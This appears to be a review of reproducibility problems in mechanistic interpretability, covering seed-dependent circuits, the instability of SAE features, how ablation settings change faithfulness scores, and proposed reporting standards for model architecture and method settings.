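In a model with three layers and one head in each, the two heads of an induction circuit can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained such models with different values for two initial settings: how strongly the head in layer 2 used the output of layer 1 to find a match, and how strongly the head in layer 3 used the output of layer 2.

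| Circuit that formed | Initial connections that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | A strong connection from layer 2 to layer 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | A strong connection from layer 1 to layer 2 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Strong connections from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3 |

The first result is unsurprising, because the circuit begins with an advantage. The other two are stranger, since each circuit benefited from a connection it does not use. Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits starting in layer 1 help each other because they share a previous-token head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. A strong connection from layer 2 to layer 3 might therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3. Plots of training runs with 12 seeds seem to fit this explanation, but it remains tentative.

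A small change in the starting weights could switch the result between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the other two, because the boundaries between them were sharp. A replicator might therefore find an induction circuit in different layers from the published one without making a mistake. However, these models had no MLPs and only three heads. Larger models have room for several induction circuits at once, so the starting weights may have less influence on whether a particular one forms.

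Sharma, Dawes and Raval found a similar case by accident. They trained two-layer models, with one head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets. To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. In their main models, the second-layer head put about 98% or more of its attention on that bracket. In models trained on harder versions of the task, blocking this single connection cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points.

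One other seed reached similar accuracy using the first layer instead. Sharma and colleagues found another exception when they trained four models, each with a different seed, to match a verb to its subject. In three of the models, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The fourth passed some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the connection in both layers.

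The paper's main text describes the bracket mechanism as stable across seeds, and the exception is in an appendix. Someone who read only the main text and trained a model that learned the first-layer solution could easily conclude that the finding had failed to replicate. There are also too few seeds to tell how common that solution is.

### Features in rotated directions

Models trained from different seeds may represent the same features in different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this with nine Pythia-70M seeds and several tiny bracket models. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed's residual stream and used it to reconstruct another seed's. From the third of Pythia's six layers onward, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation.

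McCann then ran both models on the same text and found the rotation R that best aligned their activations:

R = the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two models' activations, each with its mean subtracted. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance in the other Pythia seeds. The rotations were indistinguishable from random ones. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and a random rotation in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions should give about √(2 × 512) = 32.

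McCann concludes that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the models share features. In the bracket models, the autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Much of the recovery after rotation could therefore come from matching the mean and covariance.

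A more direct test is whether a feature is active at the same points in a text for both seeds. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, which still leaves most of the variation in when features are active unexplained.

Another of McCann's results is difficult to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed, and the autoencoders' feature directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions should be below 0.2. The directions may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training. In that case, the close match would be little evidence about Pythia itself.

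Rotation did not make the models' circuits interchangeable either. In the bracket models, McCann could not bring the weights of different seeds into close agreement, even after rotating them and reordering their heads and neurons. The effects of ablating components correlated only moderately between seeds (0.52 to 0.69). McCann also proposes rotating steering vectors to make them work in other seeds, but the reported experiments show only that unrotated vectors transfer badly.

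The results give a good reason to check that a published feature direction still works before copying it into a retrained model. The same caution applies between checkpoints, since an autoencoder trained at step 3,000 of one Pythia run failed at the final step, 143,000, until McCann applied a rotation.

### What one, five or fifty seeds can support

A single trained model can show that a circuit exists in that model, but it says little about how often the same training recipe produces the circuit. If n independently trained models all have it, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

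1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column below shows the probability of missing an alternative circuit, assuming that one run in ten produces it.

| Number of models, all with the finding | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of missing a circuit that forms in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.5% |

Five seeds are enough to reveal a common alternative circuit, such as one with a head that appears in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others, but too few to show that a circuit is universal, even for one architecture. With fifty seeds, researchers can estimate how often each circuit forms and test whether a setting such as weight decay changes the proportions.

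They would need to report more than an average to do this. A stability of 0.70 could mean that every other model has a moderately similar head, or that half of them have a perfect match and the other half score 0.40, which would suggest two distinct solutions. Bali and colleagues plot the individual comparisons for one 8-layer configuration, so readers can check which is the case there. But all their scores for a configuration depend on a single anchor, and another anchor might have given different values.

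Running more seeds doesn't make up for testing a narrow range of models. Fifty runs with the same data, optimizer and positional scheme show how much the results vary with the seed under those conditions, but the results may not hold under others.

None of these studies traces a failed replication to an unreported seed or optimizer setting, and chance alone can explain a failure. If a circuit forms in 80% of runs, one retraining in five will fail to produce it even when the paper describes everything correctly. Three failures in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so a replicator with enough compute should retrain twice more before blaming a missing detail.

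## Settings of the interpretability method itself

Two teams that analyse the same weights can report different features or circuits because the methods for finding them have their own settings. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of Llama 3 8B and changed only the autoencoder's random seed, the runs shared only 30% of their features. In another comparison, the circuits that two popular methods found for the same task were less similar than the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks. A mismatch between two studies is therefore weak evidence that their models differ until someone has measured how much the result varies when the weights stay the same.

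### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE takes a vector of activations h and calculates

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the strength of each feature, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the active ones. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

where R(z) is a penalty for activating many features and α sets its weight. In the original design, σ is a ReLU and R is the sum of the feature strengths, known as an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs instead keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature.

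This loss has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different features that rebuild h about equally well. To measure how different, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

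By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Feature overlap fell when the SAEs had more features or activated more of them at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even when Paulo and Belrose controlled for the number of active features. This helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

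Features that appear in only one SAE can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A replicator who trains a new SAE could therefore miss a published feature that was real in the original one. The risk is probably lower for features highlighted in papers, because features that recurred in more SAEs tended to have more accurate descriptions.

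Reusing a seed can cause the opposite mistake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Other researchers had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

### Whether unstable features matter

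Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replied to these findings with a much larger experiment. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. For every feature i in one SAE, they estimated the chance of finding it again:

pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a feature whose cosine similarity to i is at least 0.7) / 95

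They called a feature stable if pᵢ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the rule, which compares only the decoder directions, is looser.

The unstable features contributed little to the SAE's output. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so the team switched off four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Even then, removing the unstable features barely affected how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, and it did little harm to GPT-2's predictions when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. Removing stable features did much more damage to both. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic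 descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often represent the same region of activation space in different ways. In two dimensions, for example, three features spaced 120° apart can rebuild any point in the plane. Another run might produce three features rotated by 60° from the first set. These can also rebuild any point, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its closest counterpart in the first set, so none counts as a match.

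The team reproduced this effect with artificial 32-dimensional data containing 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also closely approximated those of other runs.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less decisive than the artificial example because the unstable features span many dimensions. Their effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they effectively use) was 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable features. In a residual stream of 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, that is about 450 to 500. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature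 arises in this way.

### Which type of SAE is most consistent

The same team compared several SAE types on the same layer and with the same number of features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
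| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU SAEs were the most consistent but rebuilt the activations least accurately. JumpReLU matched the best TopK result for accuracy with a third as many unstable features, so this trade-off is not strict. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the main TopK SAE's features were still unstable.

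Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached the opposite ranking, with TopK among the most consistent types and ReLU behind it. They measured consistency as the average similarity of the best one-to-one pairing m between two sets of n features:

consistency = (1/n) · max over m of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

TopK SAEs had an average similarity of about 0.80 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. In another part of the same model, Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features passed a strict test. These results are compatible because the average similarity can be 0.80 even if fewer than 80% of features pass such a test.

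The disagreement about ReLU may come from rarely active features. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the rarest group of features had an average similarity of 0.51 and the most common group 0.96. Their ReLU SAEs contained more rare features, which pulled down the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives unused features, which may have prevented this drop. Song and colleagues were also the only team to choose each SAE type's settings to maximise consistency. The finding that TopK SAEs are less stable than ReLU SAEs therefore depends on how the SAEs are trained, and a replicator could reverse it without changing the language model.

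Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency as an essential test of an SAE and report it routinely. They argue mathematically that it is achievable. Only one set of features fits, apart from reordering and rescaling, if exactly k features are active, the SAE rebuilds the data perfectly, and the data are varied enough. Real SAEs miss some variance, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

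Even a good SAE can learn different features from one training run to the next if it is the wrong size. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 artificial ones. Its best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The spare capacity allowed several good versions of the same feature, and the SAE learned different ones in each run.

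Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat SAE features as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as the definitive list of features the model uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a division chosen for its usefulness is more valuable to science if it is stable. How much stability a study needs depends on its claim. One SAE is enough to show that a direction in a model responds to legal citations and that changing it affects the output. A study needs several SAEs to claim that it has listed the model's features or shown that one is absent.

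### Transcoders and lost geometry

Transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, have similar settings. Lindsey and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 using a "replacement score", the share of influence in an attribution graph that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than ones that write to a single layer, even with about the same number of parameters.

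Transcoders that imitated the model more closely did not always produce better graphs. Adding a direct linear connection to a single-layer transcoder reduced its reconstruction error on GPT-2 but usually lowered the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same change helped overall. In another test on GPT-2, extra training reduced the divergence between the predictions of the model with transcoders and those of the original model from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Two teams could therefore draw graphs of the same prompt with different amounts of unexplained computation, and each could argue that its transcoder was more accurate.

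Other choices, such as pruning, come after training. Lindsey and colleagues found that researchers who want a sparse graph should train a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as they finally need, then prune. A path missing from the graph might therefore be absent from the model, poorly captured by the transcoder or removed by pruning.

Transcoders can also "shatter" geometric structures, which is how Lindsey and colleagues explain the missing helix in their graphs of addition. A sparse method can cover a curve with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it. Someone who looked for the Clock's circles with an SAE might find features for separate ranges of numbers and conclude that the network had learned something else.

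### How ablation settings change a circuit's score

Circuits have a longer record of this problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reimplemented tests of published circuits, including the IOI circuit, and varied the method. A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full model's performance when researchers ablate everything else. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that define such a test:

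| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, SAE features |
| What to ablate | Whole components (nodes), connections between them (edges) or complete paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt (resampling) |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those where the circuit says a component doesn't matter |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
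| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They classified seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

For the IOI circuit, the score is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablation. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%. They described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values rather than averages, and when they ablated at every token position.

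The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone produces 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. A percentage can grow this large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

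Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change the question being asked, so no setting is correct for every purpose. They showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. The model calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, which has no effect and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation removes them and makes it seem essential. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model and a similar one, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

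### Different circuits that work equally well

Automatic methods can also find different circuits when only the words in the prompts change. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a copying task in which a sequence of five words appears twice and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data and added a mixed control group. They searched for circuits with ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. They used three sets of prompts for each of the five groups in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

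The team measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model. It was slightly higher for circuits from the same frequency band, which looks like evidence that models process rare and common words differently.

Tests of function showed otherwise. When the team added the connections found in only one band's circuit to the core that all five groups shared, those connections improved accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own. Repeated searches within a band gave similar results. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on another set's prompts as on its own. A replicator's circuit may therefore carry out the published mechanism even if it contains few of the published connections.

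Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits differed in structure and function. The negative result for word frequency is limited because they did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

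The team also tested circuits in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected connection. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the shared core by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, on a scale from 0 to 1. A paper's choice of test can therefore determine whether the same list of connections looks nearly complete or almost useless.

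### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They used six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, and five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit S contained the parts selected in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit Cᵢ that belongs to S:

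reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

The specificity measure compared the accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Median reuse | Extra damage from a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

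Circuits made of large components were consistent but barely specific to the task, while circuits made of neurons were task-specific but inconsistent. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. A team studying heads and a team studying neurons could therefore disagree about whether a circuit generalizes, even if both analysed the same model correctly.

Part of the contrast comes from the number of heads and MLPs in the model. Gemma 2 2B has 234 in total, so each example's circuit has about 23 members. Only 26 of the 234 are MLPs, but MLPs made up more than 90% of the members of the Gemma models' task circuits. A circuit with that proportion of MLPs has to include most of the model's MLPs, whatever the task.

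The numbers above come from EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. Li and Subramani repeated the work with RelP, which replaces the gradient with another way of tracing influence backwards. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A circuit's contents can thus depend more on the search method than on the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

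### When the score favours the worse circuit

A faithfulness score can also be used to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. The score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. They then recorded how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full model. They call a pair "misranked" if the score favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts.

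They ran four search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks. On the four tasks that used ordinary pretrained language models, resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. Most of these errors had little effect, since the favoured circuit was only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average.

Other replacement values could make the errors far more serious. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made small and large changes to known circuits while keeping their size fixed. For the greater-than task, resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs, while zero ablation misranked 53.4%, and the circuits that wrongly scored higher were 25.5 points worse on average. But zero ablation did better than averages when the team compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions, misranking 3.9% of pairs rather than 33.9%.

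Geng and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the ablation itself, because the components inside a circuit receive unnatural inputs from outside it. For 100 misranked pairs, they searched for outside signals that would correct the ranking when restored to their normal values, and they succeeded in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. These cases are more informative because restoring most of the signals makes any circuit behave more like the full model.

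The check on new prompts also used resampling, so it is not a neutral measure of the mechanism. It counts answers, whereas the score compares probabilities, so the two will sometimes disagree even when neither is faulty. The results are still a good reason to repeat circuit comparisons with more than one replacement value.

### Separating the tool from the model

These studies suggest a procedure for a replicator whose result differs from the published one:

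1. **Repeat the original analysis on the original weights with the original settings.** If the result doesn't appear, the cause can't be a difference between models. It is more likely to be the code, the data or an unstated setting of the method.
2. **Keep the weights fixed and vary the tool.** For features, train several SAEs with different seeds, then change their type and size. For circuits, change the prompts, the replacement value, the search method and whether the test ablates components or connections, one at a time. Record how far the result moves.
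3. **Keep the tool fixed and vary the model.** Include models that differ only in their training seed, then models that differ in the architecture choice under suspicion.
4. **Compare the two ranges.** A difference between models is convincing only if it is larger than the variation from the tool and from the training seed.

| Same weights, different tool settings | Same tool settings, different models | Likely cause of the mismatch |
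|---|---|---|
| Result changes | Result holds | The tool |
| Result holds | Result changes | The model |
| Result changes | Result changes | Possibly both: repeat the comparison under each tool setting |
| Result holds | Result holds | Something else, such as a bug or different data |

Suppose a paper reports that a circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference, and a replicator who retrains the model gets 60%. If reasonable ablation settings give values from 55% to 110% on the original weights, the 60% is no evidence that the models differ. If those settings give 80–90% on the original weights and 55–65% on several retrained models, the training probably caused the gap.

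Varying the interpretability method's settings first makes sense because it doesn't require retraining the language model. It can still take a lot of compute, and Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their circuit searches. They recommend keeping the connections that appear in most repeated searches, which removes much of the noise before comparing models. Within one set of weights, researchers can also test whether two circuits are interchangeable by running each on the other's prompts.

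For SAEs, keeping the tool fixed should mean using the same training recipe with several seeds, because using a single seed for every model could make the models' features look more alike than they are. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. Its SAE features could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, but hardly any were stable across seeds. A finding that also appears in a random model probably comes from the tool.

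The same setting can suit one model better than another. The linear connection usually made transcoder graphs worse on GPT-2 but improved them on Llama 3.2 1B. If a replicator compared these models using only one transcoder design, some of the apparent difference between them could come from how well the design suited each model. Using both designs on both models would show whether the difference remains.

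## Reporting standards and released checkpoints

A reporting standard that covered only architecture would have missed most of the problems that replicators have documented. Those problems came from badly filtered prompts, unstated intervention settings and explanations that nobody had tested thoroughly enough. A full architecture record is still worthwhile because it takes the original authors very little effort and spares anyone who retrains the model from guessing. Released weights also remove the guesswork, but only for the released models.

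| Known problem | What would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts in *Competition of Mechanisms* failed the paper's own filter | Public data, and someone who checked them |
| Yu, Merullo and Pavlick did not state at which positions they changed attention | A record of the intervention's settings |
| Hong found six details missing from Anthropic's emotion study | The same |
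| Two teams explained the same kind of permutation network differently | A test that each explanation could have failed |
| Sharma and colleagues reported a rival bracket circuit only in an appendix | Results for every seed in the main text |
| Lindsey and colleagues used two names for one Llama model | An exact checkpoint name |
| S, Sojitra and Chauhan's equations for latent attention differ from DeepSeek's | The code, or an exact parameter count |

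Only the last two problems concern the description of a model's architecture, and neither is known to have made a replication fail.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to state in its *PaperChecklist* whether their paper discloses the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results. The guidance calls for a full description of the architecture when a new architecture is the paper's main contribution. Interpretability papers usually present findings about an existing architecture, so their authors could honestly answer "yes" without giving the number of attention heads or the positional encoding scheme.

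Other conferences have used similarly broad questions. In 2021, the *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, asked for a clear description of the model, a link to the code and the number of parameters in each model. IJCAI, a general AI conference, has reviewers rate how easily others could reproduce the results. It encourages authors to share code but does not require it if reviewers are convinced that the results are reproducible in principle.

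Broad questions leave authors to decide which details matter, which they often can't know in advance. Few people would have guessed that adding two inputs instead of concatenating them could change how a network does modular addition until Zhong and colleagues compared the two. Reviewers are also unlikely to notice a missing setting unless they try to build the model.

Conferences can also reward people who try to replicate findings. In 2026, researchers with reproducibility papers accepted by the journal TMLR could apply to present them at NeurIPS through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

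### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues want to supplement peer review with a public platform where anyone can examine interpretability claims at any time. They propose three parts:

1. **Continuous review.** Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and unfinished results that don't amount to a paper.
2. **Community guidelines.** Users would debate proposed rules, cite experiments for and against them, and revise them as the field changes.
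3. **Claim tracking.** Each claim would link to the particular experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, people following the claim would receive a warning.

Much useful criticism exists but is hard to find. Lan and colleagues mention a LessWrong commenter who retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and the commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who knows the circuit only from the original paper would probably never see this result.

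Claim tracking could have alerted anyone relying on the results of *Competition of Mechanisms* to the faulty prompts once Dotsinski and colleagues reported them. However, someone still had to find the error first by opening the dataset and counting the faulty prompts. Groups such as Second Look Research and tools such as MechEvalAgent could do more of this checking.

The proposal mentions architecture only briefly, in a list of example guidelines. There, Lan and colleagues call for standard documentation of random seeds, architecture, training procedure and data sources, and for version control of checkpoints. They also suggest that researchers rerun published experiments with small changes, such as different initial weights. Such reruns would test whether a finding survives retraining, which documentation alone cannot do.

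A worked example shows why auditors need to do more than collect details. Auditors examine an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. They record the checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware and code version, and reproduce the main plots. These complete records make the audit possible, but the auditors find the error only when they change the measurement. The study scored components by the probability of the label "urgent", but several of them have little or no effect on the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent".

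Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would depend on a community of users, which they have not yet built. They hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications will attract researchers who currently get little credit for such work. They cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which sets out the minimum information researchers should report about a microarray experiment. A similar standard for reporting model architecture would not require a new platform.

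### Stating causal assumptions

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) focuses on the step from an experiment to its interpretation. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to support a particular causal claim. Suppose patching a head changes a model's answer. To conclude that the head normally produces the answer by a certain route, researchers must assume, among other things, that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is usually dormant.

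Lin and Liu borrow the idea from economics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions. They want authors of interpretability papers to:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim
2. name the strategy that supports it
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section
4. provide, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it
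5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu selected ten papers from several branches of the field and found no section devoted to these assumptions in any of them. Five of the papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no such section. This second result is weak evidence because the coders saw the abstracts but not the full texts. The coders also agreed only slightly better than chance on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's kappa = 0.26).

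In the dispute over permutations, interventions supported the coset explanation even in a network it could not describe. The fourth requirement, to specify an unfavourable result in advance, might have exposed this weakness earlier.

Lin and Liu do not ask for architecture details or training seeds. Their approach could cover both, since a paper that draws conclusions about "transformers" from one model assumes that other models would learn the same mechanism. Listing that assumption would prompt authors to say how many models they checked. Lin and Liu also mistakenly describe Anthropic's 2023 study of sparse autoencoders, which used a one-layer model, as work on GPT-2, which shows the value of naming models exactly.

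The proposal exempts authors who avoid causal language, so some might reword their abstracts instead of testing their assumptions.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate each finding in five ways: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the finding explains, how stable it is, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. To measure stability, they run the interpretability method K times with different seeds and calculate

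agreement = 1/(K(K − 1)) · Σ over i ≠ j of Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)

Here Fᵢ is the set of features or circuit components found in run i, and Align measures how similar two sets are. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the sum counts each pair twice, so the agreement is 3.6/6, or 0.6.

Readers could have seen from this score that many SAE features change from one run to the next. It would not have shown whether the features survive retraining the language model, because the seeds apply only to the interpretability method. A method with no random steps, such as ablating each head in turn on fixed prompts, would always score 1.

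Researchers could apply the same formula to several retrained models by first matching the heads across models, then letting Fᵢ be the finding in model i. Publishing both scores would be more informative than publishing either alone. If repeated runs on the same weights have an agreement of 0.6 and runs on retrained models also score 0.6, there is no sign that retraining adds variation.

Barez and colleagues also suggest a measure of how much a result depends on the method's settings:

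sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

If reasonable ablation settings gave a circuit scores of 60%, 87% and 120%, its sensitivity (the range divided by the mean) would be 60/89, or 0.67. With a similar calculation for the IOI circuit, early readers could have seen how much the original 87% depended on the choice of ablation.

### A minimal architecture record

A record of the model could fit in one table. The reasons below for reporting each setting come mostly from experiments in which that setting changed a finding or made it harder to interpret.

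| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model name, version and training step | The heads that carry out a task can change during training |
| Tokenizer and vocabulary size | They determine what counts as one position |
| Number of layers, width and MLP size | They set the space available for a circuit |
| Activation function, and any gates or experts | The weights do not reveal the activation function |
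| Query heads, key-value heads and head dimension | The same matrices can fit several head counts |
| Attention mask and range in each layer | They limit which tokens a head can use |
| Positional scheme, with its base, slopes, rotated fraction and layers | "RoPE" covers many different designs |
| Type and position of every normalization | Placement affects tools such as the logit lens |
| Which layers have bias terms | Qwen2.5 relies on them for some positional heads |
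| Order of attention and MLP within a layer | Ablating attention also changes the MLP's input if the MLP comes second |
| How inputs combine, and every output | Concatenating inputs led to different modular-addition networks |
| Initial weights, and any shared or frozen ones | They can determine where a circuit forms |
| Optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, dropout, batch size and steps | "AdamW" does not specify the weight decay |
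| Training data, their order and sequence lengths | They affect which mechanisms a model learns and where they work |
| Number of seeds, and what each one controls | A seed can change the weights, the data order or both |
| Exact number of trained parameters | It can reveal a missing or misdescribed part |

Researchers studying GPT-2 small could cite the released configuration for most of this record. Those who train their own models would need to fill in every row. The record does not cover the interpretability method, so it would not have filled any of the six gaps that Hong found. Researchers should report the method's settings, including the exact tokens and layers they intervened on, in a second table.

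The set-up table in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* comes close to this standard. McCann reports that the small bracket model has two layers, a width of 64, four heads of dimension 16 and MLPs with 256 ReLU neurons. The table also specifies no biases, RMSNorm before each block, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a fixed positional encoding, a vocabulary of 40 tokens and a context length of 64.

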